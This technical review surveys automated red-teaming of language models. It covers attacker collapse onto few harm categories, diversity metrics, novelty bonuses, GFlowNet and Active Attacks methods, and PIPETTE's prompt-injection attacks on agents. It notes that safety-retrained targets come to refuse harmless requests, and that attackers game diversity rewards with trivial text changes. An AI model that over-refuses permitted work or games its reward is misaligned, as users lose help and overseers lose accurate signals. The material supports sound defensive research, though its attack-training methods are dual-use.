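An attacker can succeed in every harm category and with every strategy but still miss many combinations of the two, which separate counts of categories and strategies wouldn't show. *AutoRedClaw* sorts attacks on agents into 9 risk categories and 12 strategies, for 108 combinations. Within the first 500 successful attacks, the system had reached all 9 categories and all 12 strategies. But it had reached only a little over 95 combinations for attacks that trigger planted instructions, and a little over 65 for attacks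 that plant them, which left around 40 planting combinations without a success.

A small sample leaves some combinations empty even when attacks are evenly spread, so empty combinations don't always indicate collapse. If 500 successes in each stage fell at random over 108 equally likely combinations, about one combination would stay empty, so 40 empty ones would indicate real concentration. However, the plot of these results counts generated samples, not successes. At the success rates in *AutoRedClaw*, 46.1% for triggering and 20.1% for planting, 500 generated samples per stage would yield about 230 and 100 successes. If those successes fell at random, they would cover about 95 and 65 combinations, almost exactly the reported numbers. On that reading, sample size explains the empty combinations, and the system spread its attacks very evenly.

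*AutoRedClaw* notes that an unguided generator tends to concentrate on a few familiar pairings, so its system counts the attacks for each pairing and directs new ones to the neglected pairings.

Attackers should therefore be compared at equal numbers of successes, as Damianakis and Psounis do. In the invented table, a random 50 of the 500 successes would cover about five categories on average instead of six.

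### Why comparing the text misses the problem

Two popular diversity measures use only the text of the prompts. Self-BLEU scores how many short word sequences a prompt shares with other prompts from the same attacker, so a low score means little repeated wording. Embedding cosine distance uses a sentence-embedding model to turn each prompt into a vector, then takes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors and averages the results.

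Neither calculation takes harm categories into account. Questions about a neighbour's address, a colleague's medical records and a stranger's bank balance share few word sequences and may be far apart in the embedding space, but all concern privacy. Yun and colleagues found this pattern in two older methods.

Text measures can also make a broad attacker look narrow. *OpenRT* (2026), an open-source red-teaming framework, gives Rainbow Teaming a diversity score below 0.001, although that method is designed to fill a grid of categories and styles. Wang and colleagues found that its prompts filled 40% to 66% of the cells in their grid, depending on the target. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, but an attacker that used the same template for every harm would look repetitive while still covering every category.

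Comparing exact wording is particularly unreliable. Tava compared the three-word sequences in attacks on the same behaviour, and their average distance stayed within 4% of its first value throughout training, while the embedding distance in the run with a retrained target fell from 0.211 to 0.109. The attacks shared almost no three-word sequences to begin with, so the wording distance started near its maximum and could barely reflect a change of strategy. Embedding distance is sensitive to length, and Damianakis and Psounis warn that superficial edits can also inflate it.

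Embeddings are still useful for finding style collapse within a category, where counts of styles can mislead. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the concentration index for framings fell from 0.400 to 0.277, which suggests a more even mix. But the average distance between attacks with the same framing and the same goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130, so the attacks within each framing had become more alike.

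### Categorical distance

Yun and colleagues propose measuring categorical distance instead of comparing text. Each prompt becomes a list of 12 numbers, with a 1 in the position for its category and 0 everywhere else. Eleven positions stand for the harm categories of Llama Guard 2, and the twelfth is for prompts it classifies as non-toxic. The cosine distance between two such lists is 0 if the prompts share a category and 1 if they don't. Categorical distance is the average over all pairs.

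A set of six prompts, four about privacy, one hateful and one non-toxic, forms 15 pairs. Six pairs contain two privacy prompts and have a distance of 0, while the other nine have a distance of 1. The set's categorical distance is 9/15, or 0.6.

The measure is the share of pairs whose categories differ. It equals 1 minus the concentration index, with a small correction for sample size, and He and colleagues use the same formula under another name. For the 500 successes in the invented table, it comes to 0.57. Two equally common categories would give 0.50 and ten would give 0.90, so 0.57 is less diverse than it may sound. Dividing 1 by (1 − 0.57) gives 2.3 effective categories, which is easier to interpret. This is lower than the 3.0 from entropy because this measure gives rare categories less weight.

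The non-toxic position is a problem because it makes failures count as variety. Without the non-toxic prompt, the distance in the six-prompt example drops from 0.6 to 0.4. In the larger table, giving all 500 failures the non-toxic label would raise the distance from 0.57 to 0.64. Yun and colleagues plot categorical distance against the share of toxic prompts, which makes the problem easier to spot. Leaving out the non-toxic prompts would avoid it.

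### Labelling errors and the choice of list

All these category measures depend on correct labels, and coverage is especially sensitive to labelling errors. If the labeller mistook 2% of the privacy successes in the table for election falsehoods, six successes would appear in a category the attacker never tried. Coverage would rise from six categories to seven, while the concentration index would only fall from 0.43 to 0.42. Testers can guard against this by reading the few successes in rarely hit categories, or by requiring more than one success before counting a category as covered.

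Reading the samples can show whether a category label reflects actual harm. Yun and colleagues report that their attacker reached six categories, including specialised advice. Their example for that category is an ordinary medical question about how to treat tetanus, and the target gave an ordinary answer. This sample fits the category but shows no obvious harm.

QD-Score is especially sensitive to judge errors because each cell keeps the highest-scoring prompt out of many. A harmless prompt that the judge wrongly scores at 0.95 will stay in the collection and displace real attacks with lower scores.

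Style labels are less settled than harm labels, so Wang and colleagues had a second language model relabel the styles while keeping the prompts and harm scores fixed. QD-Scores fell by between 2% and 14% in all nine comparisons, but the ranking of the three methods didn't change. Rankings may therefore stay the same under a different labeller even when the absolute scores change.

Results also depend on how finely the list divides harms, even when the prompts are the same. Merging cybercrime and fraud in the table, as Llama Guard 3 would, raises the top-two share of successes from 85% to 93% and lowers the effective number of categories from 3.0 to 2.5. Splitting privacy into two equally common classes, such as locations and personal records, would instead raise the effective number to 4.6. Damianakis and Psounis report coverage at three levels of detail, with 6 classes, 34 techniques and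 132 sub-techniques. A tester could similarly report coverage of harms on both a short list and a longer one.

### During training or afterwards

Attempts collected during training come from many versions of the attacker, so a pooled tally mixes early prompts, which may be varied, with later ones that may all concern one category. Cumulative coverage is even less informative about the final attacker because it can never fall. An attacker that tried every category in its first hour and only privacy afterwards would still have full coverage.

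Counts from successive stages of training show when narrowing began. To judge the attacker that training produced, a tester should freeze it and draw a new sample. The tester should also count successes against a fixed target. Late in Tava's run with a retrained target, 57% to 65% of training attacks succeeded against the target's current version, compared with 84% of new attacks on the original. If retraining had blocked privacy attacks, for instance, successes against the current target would have looked more evenly spread across harm categories even if the attacker had not changed.

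A second sample from the same frozen attacker gives a rough estimate of the sampling error. When Tava drew one at the end of each of three runs, diversity retention changed by 0.01 to 0.04. A second sample doesn't replace repeated training, because Tava's runs with identical settings differed by much more early on.

### Reaching a verdict

To tell whether an attacker has collapsed, a tester needs to freeze it after training and measure how its attempts are distributed across harm categories. The evidence for collapse is strong if the effective number of categories is far below the untrained attacker's on the same list and the drop recurs in several training runs. The drop should also persist with a coarser or finer list and after someone has checked a sample of the labels by hand. A collapsed attacker can still have high coverage. The attacker in the table covered 90% of the categories but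 made 72% of its attempts in two of them.

A fixed cut-off can miss a real loss of diversity. Tava used a diversity retention of 0.75 as a reference line, and the slow-learning run ended at 0.705, with an uncertainty interval that reached 0.782. A rule requiring the whole interval to lie below 0.75 would not have flagged that attacker as collapsed, although it had lost almost 30% of its initial diversity.

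If attempts are spread evenly across harm categories but successes are not, the attacker hasn't neglected any category. The target may be weak in only a few categories, or the attacker may rely on a framing that works only in those. Counts of attack styles and embedding distances within each category help distinguish these two explanations.

If the attacker has made few attempts in a category, the tester can assign it a batch of goals from that category. Successes would show that the attacker had missed weaknesses when choosing its own goals. Failures would be harder to interpret, because an attacker that has practised mainly on privacy may be bad at writing election falsehoods.

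## Rewarding new attacks and new categories

If a reward for success alone narrows an attacker, an obvious remedy is to pay for variety as well. Developers add a bonus to the penalised reward described earlier, so that each prompt x earns

r(x) − β · log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) + λ · B(x)

where r(x) is the judge's harm score, the middle term is the KL penalty, B(x) measures how new the prompt is, and λ is the weight of the bonus. Methods differ mainly in what they count as new. The earliest compare text, and later ones compare strategies or cells in a grid of harm categories and attack styles.

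The bonus B(x) has to fall when the attacker repeats itself. If it were fixed, the optimum would follow the same exponential formula as before, with r(x) + λB(x) in place of r(x), and the attacker would concentrate on the prompts with the highest total.

### Distance from earlier prompts

The loosest bonus rewards any prompt that differs from earlier ones. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) borrowed this idea from research on exploration, where programs receive extra reward for reaching new situations. The researchers kept every prompt the attacker wrote during training. A new prompt received one bonus for sharing few short word sequences with the earlier prompts and another if its embedding had low cosine similarity to theirs.

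The attacker's reward also included a term for randomness, −λ_E · log p(x). Combined with the KL penalty, this term replaces β in the exponential formula with β + λ_E, which flattens the distribution. It also weakens the pull towards the starting model. On its own, the term added little variety.

The attacker was GPT-2, a model with 137 million parameters, and the targets were small models with little safety training. Over three runs per setting, the bonuses made prompts more varied. The success rate stayed about the same when the target had to continue a text and rose when it had to follow instructions. Raising the KL weight instead also made prompts more varied but lowered the success rate. However, Hong and colleagues measured all the prompts written during training, so the final attacker may have written less varied prompts than their figures suggest.

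They then tried a Llama 2 chat model that had produced no toxic responses on a published test, and found 196 prompts with responses that their classifier labelled toxic. Some of these responses were hardly harmful. In one example, Llama 2 denied that college football is a real activity. In another, it told a would-be doctor that a language model can't practise medicine, and the classifier gave that answer a 94% chance of being toxic. A novelty bonus can therefore lead an attacker to new classifier errors as well as new harms.

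### A threshold for success

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, kept the novelty bonuses but stopped maximising success. Their attacker maximises variety, provided its average harm score reaches a threshold d. Each prompt x earns its novelty bonuses plus μ · (r(x) − d), where r(x) is its harm score. Training raises the multiplier μ while the average is below the threshold and lowers it, to a minimum of zero, while the average is above.

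The argument for this design is that a prompt scoring 0.83 is about as useful to a tester as one scoring 0.96. The reward only partly reflects this, since the second prompt still earns 0.13μ more. But μ shrinks once the attacker's success rate passes a threshold, and thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave success rates of 48.5%, 68.6% and 86.9%.

Zhao and colleagues also fixed a flaw in the older embedding bonus, which depends on a prompt's average similarity to all earlier prompts. Suppose there are 10,000 earlier prompts and the attacker finds an unusual one, with a similarity of 0.1 to all of them. After the attacker has written that prompt 16 times, its average similarity is still only 0.101, so repeating it barely lowers the bonus. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours. After 16 repetitions, the neighbours are all copies, so the similarity is 1 and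 the bonus is at its minimum.

At a success rate of about 87%, the new method scored 0.75 for variety of wording, compared with 0.57 for the curiosity bonus. Its average embedding distance was 0.378, compared with 0.360, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of the curiosity bonus. At lower success rates, both methods produced more varied prompts, and the new one still scored higher.

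A success-rate threshold lets an attacker try hard categories but doesn't direct it to them. Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time in an easy category and 2% of the time in a hard one. An attacker that must average 70% could make about 23% of its attempts in the hard category, but it could also use them on new wordings of easy requests. Zhao and colleagues suggested adding a harm-category classifier to make coverage more even, though they didn't test one.

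### Cheap novelty

An attacker trained with a novelty bonus tends to learn whichever kind of novelty reduces its success the least. Yun and colleagues found this in 2025 when they retested the curiosity bonus on four open models. The curiosity bonus was one of the two older methods whose attacks varied in wording but covered few harm categories.

They also fine-tuned the targets on each method's prompts and then attacked them with prompts from all the methods. Targets trained on the curiosity attacker's prompts blocked 82.9% of attacks on average, and those trained on prompts from an attacker rewarded only for success blocked 81.5%. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. When Yun and colleagues reused the prompts to train nine other models, the two sets gave block rates within 2.5 points on eight models, and the curiosity prompts did 15 points better on the ninth. The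 two attackers used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curiosity bonus, but it shows little sign of a general benefit.

The distance between two prompts' embeddings depends more on the subject of the request than on the attack strategy, which makes it a poor guide to the kind of variety a tester wants. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 50 harmful requests. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, two prompts for the same request had an average similarity of 0.72 if they used the same strategy and 0.65 if they used different ones. Two prompts with the same strategy but different requests averaged 0.35. Across two embedding models and two lists of strategies, changing the strategy lowered similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, and changing the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37.

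A distance bonus gives a large reward for a change of subject, but this may not remedy category collapse, because requests within a single category can also differ widely in subject. Song and colleagues didn't compare changes within a category with changes between categories. When an attacker has an assigned goal, the subject is fixed, so a raw distance bonus can only reward the much smaller differences in strategy and wording.

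### New strategies

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in prompt injection. The paper examined two earlier attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which encourage varied text or random word choice. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that its attacker could satisfy the diversity rewards by changing letter case or putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack.

PISmith's attacks succeeded against a small Qwen agent on 69% of 560 training tasks, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer's. But training on PISmith's attacks protected the agent less. After the agent was trained on them with reinforcement learning, the strongest of three new attacks succeeded on 47.5% of 40 test tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. Across two agents and two training methods, PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons.

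PIPETTE pays for new strategies instead of new text. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system converts these descriptions into vectors and finds a smaller set of recurring strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. For each new attack, another language model then rates how completely the known strategies explain it, on a scale that becomes a number E between 0 and 1. The bonus is

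success × (1 − E)

where success is 1 or 0. A failed attack earns no bonus however original it is, and neither does a success that known strategies fully explain. The system rebuilds its list of strategies at intervals and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to a strategy it had abandoned.

PIPETTE also standardises each part of the reward separately within a group of attempts before adding the parts together. If all 16 attempts in a group succeed, the success reward gives the attacker no learning signal, but if only one of them uses a new strategy, that attempt still gets a coverage advantage of 3.9 before weighting. The attacker is therefore still rewarded for trying new strategies after it has learned to succeed.

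Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the strongest defence in all four comparisons. After this training, the most successful of the three new attacks had a success rate between 2.5% and 20%, compared with 12.5% to 27.5% after training on attacks from the better of the two older attackers. The smallest improvement amounts to three of the 40 test tasks. PIPETTE also collected more successful attacks than the others, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

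This is good evidence for paying for strategies, at least in prompt injection, but it doesn't test coverage of harm categories.

### New cells in a grid

A 2026 Stanford University course project tried the most direct version, rewarding the attacker for each newly reached cell. It used one training run at each setting, so the figures below can suggest explanations but can't confirm them.

The students used a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. Their attacker, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, held conversations of up to three turns with a frozen copy of the same model. One classifier decided whether the attack had succeeded, and another model assigned the attack to a cell in the grid. Each success earned a reward of 1, and the first success in a cell earned a bonus α. After 500 training conversations, the students froze the attacker and tested it on another 500.

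They also tried a penalty for returning to easy cells. Once the attacker had tried a cell at least eight times and succeeded in more than half of its last eight attempts, each further visit incurred a penalty of α × p. The last two columns give the results for p = 0.5. A cell counts as reached if at least one test attack in it succeeded.

| Bonus α | Success rate | Cells reached | Successes in top two cells | Cells lost between training and test | Success rate with penalty | Cells reached with penalty |
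|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.4% | 24 | 64.1% | 11 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 74.8% | 16 | 59.6% | 6 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 34.6% | 8 | 83.2% | 14 | 94.6% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 67.6% | 25 | 52.4% | 14 | 85.6% | 32 |
| 0.7 | 91.6% | 18 | 85.8% | 10 | 90.4% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 76.4% | 28 | 31.4% | 17 | 71.8% | 8 |

Without a bonus, the attacker succeeded 457 times. About 293 of those successes were in two cells, and the other 22 cells had seven or eight each.

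Larger bonuses had no consistent effect. At 0.7, the attacker succeeded as often as it did without a bonus, but its successes were more concentrated, with 85.8% in two cells. At 0.9, the successes were spread most evenly over cells, but the attacker more strongly favoured two risk categories, "violence and hate" and "criminal planning". A new style in a familiar category earned the same bonus as a new category, so the reward did not favour new harms. A tester concerned about category collapse could reward new categories directly.

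### First visits and reliable success

The attacker receives the bonus for each cell only once, so it is not penalized if later training makes it worse there. When tested, the frozen attacker missed between 6 and 17 of the cells reached during training. The attacker without a bonus also missed 11, so part of the loss comes from counting cells over all of training.

To separate lucky hits from dependable ones, the students counted a cell as reliable only if more than 70% of the test attempts succeeded. The attacker with a bonus of 0.9 reached four more cells than the one without a bonus, but it had only 20 reliable cells, while the one without a bonus had 23.

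The penalty did much better at one setting, a bonus of 0.5, where it raised the number of reliable cells from 15 to 30 and only three cells disappeared between training and test. Because a cell with one attempt and one success counts as reliable, a tester who uses this measure should also require a minimum number of attempts.

### Unstable training

Training failed with the same penalty at a bonus of 0.1, where the attacker succeeded in 0.2% of its test conversations. A larger penalty could also make training fail. At a bonus of 0.5, raising p from 0.5 to 1 cut the success rate from 85.6% to 1.6%, and at p = 2 the rate was 0.2%. At p = 4 the success rate was back up to 67.6%, with 18 cells.

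The students propose that the penalty works when α × p is between 0.15 and 0.25. Those limits are the values from the two runs that went well, and the partial recovery at α × p = 2 doesn't fit a simple explanation in which the penalty is either too small or too large. They never repeated a setting, though they argue that their largest effects can't be chance. Results could swing widely even within one run. With a bonus of 0.3 and no penalty, the attacker had 91.0% success and 20 cells after 300 training conversations, but finished with 34.6% success and 8 cells.

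Adding the bonus late didn't help either. The students resumed training the no-bonus attacker from its state after 300 conversations, when it reached 30 cells, this time with a bonus of 0.1. In a test cut short at 102 conversations, the resulting attacker had a 3.9% success rate and reached four cells.

Other projects have had milder versions of this problem. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a diversity reward sometimes improved both success and variety, but it made learning less stable and some runs collapsed. Hong and colleagues warn that a novelty bonus can dominate the reward unless its weight is tuned, possibly for each model or task. When Zhao and colleagues ran the curiosity attacker with its usual weights against better-defended Llama models, its success rate fell sharply.

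A bonus based on past attacks adds to the difficulty because it changes the reward for the same prompt during training. A developer should therefore repeat training with each setting several times and save intermediate versions of the attacker, since the final version may not be the best.

### How large the bonus must be

A bonus shifts the attacker to another category only if it more than makes up for the lower success rate there. In the earlier example, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time in the easy category, 20% in the medium one and 2% in the hard one. If each success earns 1, an attempt in the easy category earns 0.6 on average, ignoring the KL penalty. The table shows how large a bonus another category needs to match that.

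| What earns the bonus | Medium category | Hard category |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt in the category | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Every success in the category | 2 | 29 |

The second row is so much larger because the attacker rarely receives the bonus. If b is the bonus for a success, an attempt in the hard category has an expected reward of 0.02 × (1 + b), which matches the easy category's 0.6 when b is 29. A bonus for only the first success must be just as large, because the attacker needs 50 attempts on average to get that success, and those attempts would have earned 30 in the easy category. After that success, the easy category is again the better choice.

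The Stanford bonuses were far too small to do this. If attacks in a familiar cell succeed 90% of the time, a bonus of 0.9 makes a new cell more attractive only if attacks there already succeed at least 47% of the time. The penalty in the 32-cell run was 0.25 per visit, which lowers the value of the familiar cell from 0.9 to 0.65 and makes cells with success rates above 65% more attractive. That fits the finding that 30 of the 32 cells were reliable. The penalty probably spread the attacker over cells that were already easy and did little for the hard ones.

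Rewarding every attempt takes a much smaller bonus, but its size has to be almost exactly right. Suppose the starting model writes prompts in the easy and hard categories equally often and β is 0.1. A bonus of 0.3 for each attempt in the hard category leaves that category with 6% of attempts, 0.58 gives it half, and 0.8 gives it 90%. A fixed bonus that is slightly too large moves the collapse to another category. The tester rarely knows the gap between the categories in advance, and it changes as the attacker improves.

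A bonus that shrinks as a category fills up needs less precise tuning. Suppose each attempt earns c × (1 − the category's current share of attempts). In the same example, the hard category settles at about 22% of attempts when c is 0.8, 26% when c is 1 and 33% when c is 1.5. But this bonus also rewards failures, so the attacker can fill the hard category with prompts that have no chance of working. Making the bonus depend on success would prevent that, but a category where 2% of attempts succeed would then need a bonus many times larger.

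## Sampling in proportion to reward and retraining the target

Testers have to tune a novelty bonus against success rates they rarely know. Two other remedies need no bonus. One trains the attacker to match the whole distribution of successful prompts, sampling each in proportion to its reward, instead of maximising average reward. The other retrains the target to refuse the attacks found so far, so that the easy category stops earning the attacker reward.

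### The trajectory-balance loss

In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce outputs with probability proportional to their reward. A prompt with half the reward of another should therefore appear half as often.

Training minimises the trajectory-balance loss. For a prompt x, it is

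L(x) = (log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

Here p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, found by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in x. R(x) is the reward for x. Z is a single number, learned along with the attacker, that estimates the total reward of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only when p(x) = R(x)/Z, which makes each prompt's probability exactly proportional to its reward.

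Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, and Z has its correct value of 10. The attacker should write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If it writes the first prompt 90% of the time, the expression in brackets is log(10 × 0.9/6), or 0.41, and training makes that prompt less likely even though it has the highest reward. If it writes the third prompt 1% of the time, the expression is log(10 × 0.01/1), or −2.3, and training makes that prompt more likely.

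The reward has two factors:

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

The first uses s(x), the geometric mean of the judge's harm scores over several responses from the target. The second uses the prompt's probability under the frozen starting model, which keeps prompts readable. Lee and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and set β to 0.1 and γ to 1.

The loss is valid for prompts written by any version of the attacker, so the attacker can learn from old attempts. Lee and colleagues stored prompts and their rewards in a replay buffer. Each training example was equally likely to come from the buffer or from the current attacker, and they sometimes raised or lowered the current attacker's randomness. A rare success could therefore be reused in training many times without querying the target again.

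This stage alone did poorly against safety-trained targets. Only 11.6% of its prompts drew toxic responses from Gemma-2b-it, a small open model. Lee and colleagues added a supervised stage. They kept every prompt with a harm score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100, then trained the original starting model to imitate those prompts. The success rate rose to 85.2%. In a run against a Llama 2 model, the second stage took about two hours and the first took almost 42.

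Imitation flattens the distribution, because a prompt that scores 0.75 counts as much as one that scores 0.99. It also made the method less sensitive to β. Across values from 0.01 to 1, the first stage alone lost much of either its variety or its success, while the attacker trained by imitation balanced the two better.

### Why easy categories still dominate

Sampling "in proportion to reward" strongly favors easy categories because the harm score is first raised to a power, which is ten when β is 0.1. In the earlier example, the average harm scores in the easy, medium and hard categories are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.02. Sampling in plain proportion to those scores would give the easy category 73% of attempts. With the tenth power, an easy prompt is 59,049 times as likely as a medium one, assuming every response gets its category's average score and the starting model writes both prompts equally often.

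Yun and colleagues instead use exp(r/β) as the first factor, where r is the ordinary average of the harm scores. Their attacker's target distribution is then exactly the KL-penalised optimum, with 98% of attempts in the easy category. The GFlowNet loss changes how training approaches that optimum but not the optimum itself.

Lee and colleagues' reward formula also heavily penalizes prompts that work only most of the time. Suppose the five responses to one prompt all score 0.99, while another prompt gets 0.99 four times and 0.01 once. The first prompt's reward is 9,801 times the second's under Lee and colleagues' formula, but only about seven times under Yun and colleagues'. A category where the target occasionally refuses can therefore almost vanish under Lee and colleagues' formula.

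A category's share of attempts depends on how many working prompts it has as well as on their quality. If 900 privacy prompts and 100 hate prompts all earn the same reward and are equally natural, perfect proportional sampling puts 90% of attempts in privacy. The imitation stage inherits this imbalance from the collected prompts it trains on.

The loss also cannot correct a gap that the attacker never encounters. A neglected prompt has a large loss, as in the three-prompt example, but that loss affects training only if the prompt comes up during training. The replay buffer keeps rare successes but does not produce new ones. The collapsed attacker in the opening example was a GFlowNet trained with both stages.

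Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) say in *Stable-GFlowNet* that training can also miss the ideal distribution because Z is hard to estimate and judges are noisy. Their proposed loss compares prompts in pairs, which makes Z cancel out. In their tests, 94% of a plain GFlowNet's 1,024 prompts succeeded, but the successes formed only about 18 distinct groups. Their full method produced 134 groups with a 93% success rate.

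Most of that gain may come from replacing the starting-model factor with a fluency filter. With the ordinary loss, that replacement raised the number of groups from 14 to 67, while changing only the loss raised it from 14 to 20. However, the groups are based on embedding similarity, so many of them could fall within a single harm category.

### The Active Attacks cycle

Yun and colleagues kept the GFlowNet loss and changed the target during the search. Their method, Active Attacks, repeats four steps:

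1. The attacker trains for 1,000 steps against the current target, and every prompt that scores above a threshold enters a permanent collection.
2. The target receives each collected prompt with an instruction to refuse it, which produces a set of refusals.
3. The target trains on those prompts and refusals for 200 steps, without the instruction.
4. The attacker returns to its starting parameters with an empty replay buffer.

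A full run has 5,000 attack steps and four retrainings of the target. A new attacker then learns to imitate all the collected prompts, so the final prompts draw on every round.

Without the reset, an attacker that has specialised in privacy would begin the next round with prompts that now fail, so it would get little reward to learn from. The old buffer would make this worse, because its rewards come from the earlier target and would keep steering the attacker towards privacy.

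Retraining added 1 hour and 18 minutes (5.8%) to an attack run of 22 hours and 34 minutes. Variety levelled off after five rounds, with samples in six of the eleven categories. More rounds of the same kind would probably not have reached the other five.

Yun and colleagues trained four small targets to refuse 1,024 prompts from each attacker, then tested them with prompts from all six attackers. Targets trained on GFlowNet prompts blocked 91.0% on average, and those trained on Active Attacks prompts blocked 99.7%.

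These averages understate the difference because two of the six attackers were so weak that untuned targets already blocked about 98% of their prompts, and because each method was also tested on its own prompts. On prompts from the other three trained attackers, the averages are 82.9% for GFlowNet and 99.7% for Active Attacks.

The tests also limited prompts to 20 tokens and responses to 30, so the judge often evaluated only the opening of an answer.

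### The 400-fold ratio

In the most quoted comparison of the two methods, Yun and colleagues attacked GFlowNet-trained targets with Active Attacks prompts, and Active Attacks-trained targets with GFlowNet prompts. They report a ratio of about 440 between the two success rates, but this figure comes from only one of the four targets.

| Target | Active Attacks prompts on GFlowNet-trained target | GFlowNet prompts on Active Attacks-trained target | Ratio |
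|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% | about 450 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.80% | 0.00% | undefined |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17% | 0.65% | 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32% | 0.26% | 120 |

If each of the three runs used 1,024 test prompts, the 0.07% corresponds to two successes out of 3,072. One success fewer would have doubled the ratio, and no successes would have made it undefined. The 31.28% is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points between runs.

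The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, but the two rates come from different attackers facing different targets. The gap in percentage points is a better summary: about 31 points for Qwen and 28 on average over the four targets. Kwon and colleagues' comparison with GFlowNet has the same weakness. Their rates were 22.53% and 0.03%, and the lower rate matches a single success in 3,072 prompts.

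### Safety training on skewed attacks

The better evidence for Active Attacks comes from using its prompts to train other models. Yun and colleagues trained nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on prompts found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen target. Training on the Active Attacks prompts gave block rates between 97.5% and 99.4% across the nine models. Training on GFlowNet prompts gave block rates between 56% and 99.7%, with a slightly higher block rate than Active Attacks on one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

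Training on the GFlowNet prompts protected the three larger Qwen models less well than training on prompts from an attacker that had only seen a few examples. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the protection rates were 62% with the GFlowNet prompts and 76% with the others. Results varied between runs by about as much as this difference, so the ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign that thousands of steps of attack training produced better safety data. The test set included Active Attacks' own prompts, which favours that method.

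A milder skew in the training prompts may do less damage. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines harm categories that each made up under 5% of the training prompts, and 14% together. Before training with the paper's method, 29.7% of responses in these categories were harmful, against 16.5% in the better-represented ones. Training cut both rates by about three quarters, to 7.5% and 4.4%, so refusals evidently generalized to harms with few examples, although responses in those categories were still harmful more often.

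Training on a skewed mix of attack styles can also leave gaps in the target's defenses. *AutoRed* (2025) reports large safety gains on test prompts that resembled the training prompts in style. After Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target alongside their attacker, 4.7% of HarmBench attacks succeeded against it, compared with 24.0% of attacks from DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks. They suspect the attacker's narrow framings caused the difference. Another co-training method matched the HarmBench figure and lowered the DAN success rate to 10.3%, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

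### How far refusal must spread

Active Attacks depends on refusal spreading throughout the easy category, so that the attacker can't find new wordings there, without reaching the other categories, where it would hide failures. The table applies the KL-penalised formula to the earlier three-category example, with β = 0.1. "Blocked" means the average reward falls to 0.02.

| What the retrained target blocks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
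|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Half of the easy prompts | 96% | 4% | 0.6% |
| All of the easy prompts | 12% | 75% | 12% |
| All of the easy and medium prompts | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Blocking half of the easy prompts barely changes the attacker's behavior, because the other half still earn as much reward as before. Blocking all of them works as intended. In the last row, the perfectly even spread of attempts would conceal the fact that the attacker now succeeds only 2% of the time in the medium category, where the original target fails 20% of the time.

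Yun and colleagues' results suggest that refusal spreads between categories. The printed samples from their simplest attacker are all about network intrusion. Once the Qwen target had learned to refuse that attacker's prompts, it blocked 88% of prompts from the privacy-focused GFlowNet attacker, up from 9%. Similar wording may explain part of this increase, and a few samples don't establish what each attacker wrote in every run. But if a search had started with network intrusion, the retrained target could have looked resistant to privacy attacks even though the original had blocked few of them.

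Refusal can also spread to harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) argues that training a model to refuse one prompt makes it more likely to refuse any prompt it represents similarly. In its experiments, safety training led models to refuse over 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to harmless phrases in the training prompts, which models learn to treat as cues for refusal.

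Active Attacks faces this risk because its collection contains ordinary questions. The printed examples include the tetanus question and a request for a strategy to keep other people out of one's own network. Yun and colleagues found that the retrained Qwen model's scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed. None of these benchmarks measures refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so part of the 99.7% block rate could come from a target that refuses too much. Bullwinkel and colleagues guarded against this by mixing harmless requests into the target's training and rewarding helpful answers to them. After training, their target answered 93.6% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in one test set, compared with 95.6% before.

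### Testing the original again

After the first retraining, every successful attack is against an altered model. The original may refuse the same prompt, since fine-tuning can create weaknesses as well as remove them. Reporting failures of the original therefore requires testing each collected prompt on it.

Yun and colleagues partly checked this by running prompts from the final Active Attacks attacker on the four original targets. On average, 89% succeeded, and 77% did on Qwen. Most of the prompts therefore exposed real failures of the original models, at least according to the judge. But the results aren't divided by category, so the success rate could still be low in the categories found last. For example, if 70% of the Qwen prompts concerned privacy and all of those worked, only about a quarter of the others would have succeeded.

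Rerunning the collection on the original target corrects only one kind of error. It misses any prompt that the retrained target refused but the original would have answered, because that prompt never entered the collection. To catch these failures, a tester would also have to run the unsuccessful prompts from later rounds on the original, or at least a random sample from each category.

### Why ordinary co-training differs

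Many systems alternate between training the attacker and training the target. This resembles Active Attacks, but it does not necessarily push the attacker toward new attacks. In Tava's experiments, alternating training delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it, and Wallace and colleagues found that self-play against a single target often collapsed onto narrow strategies.

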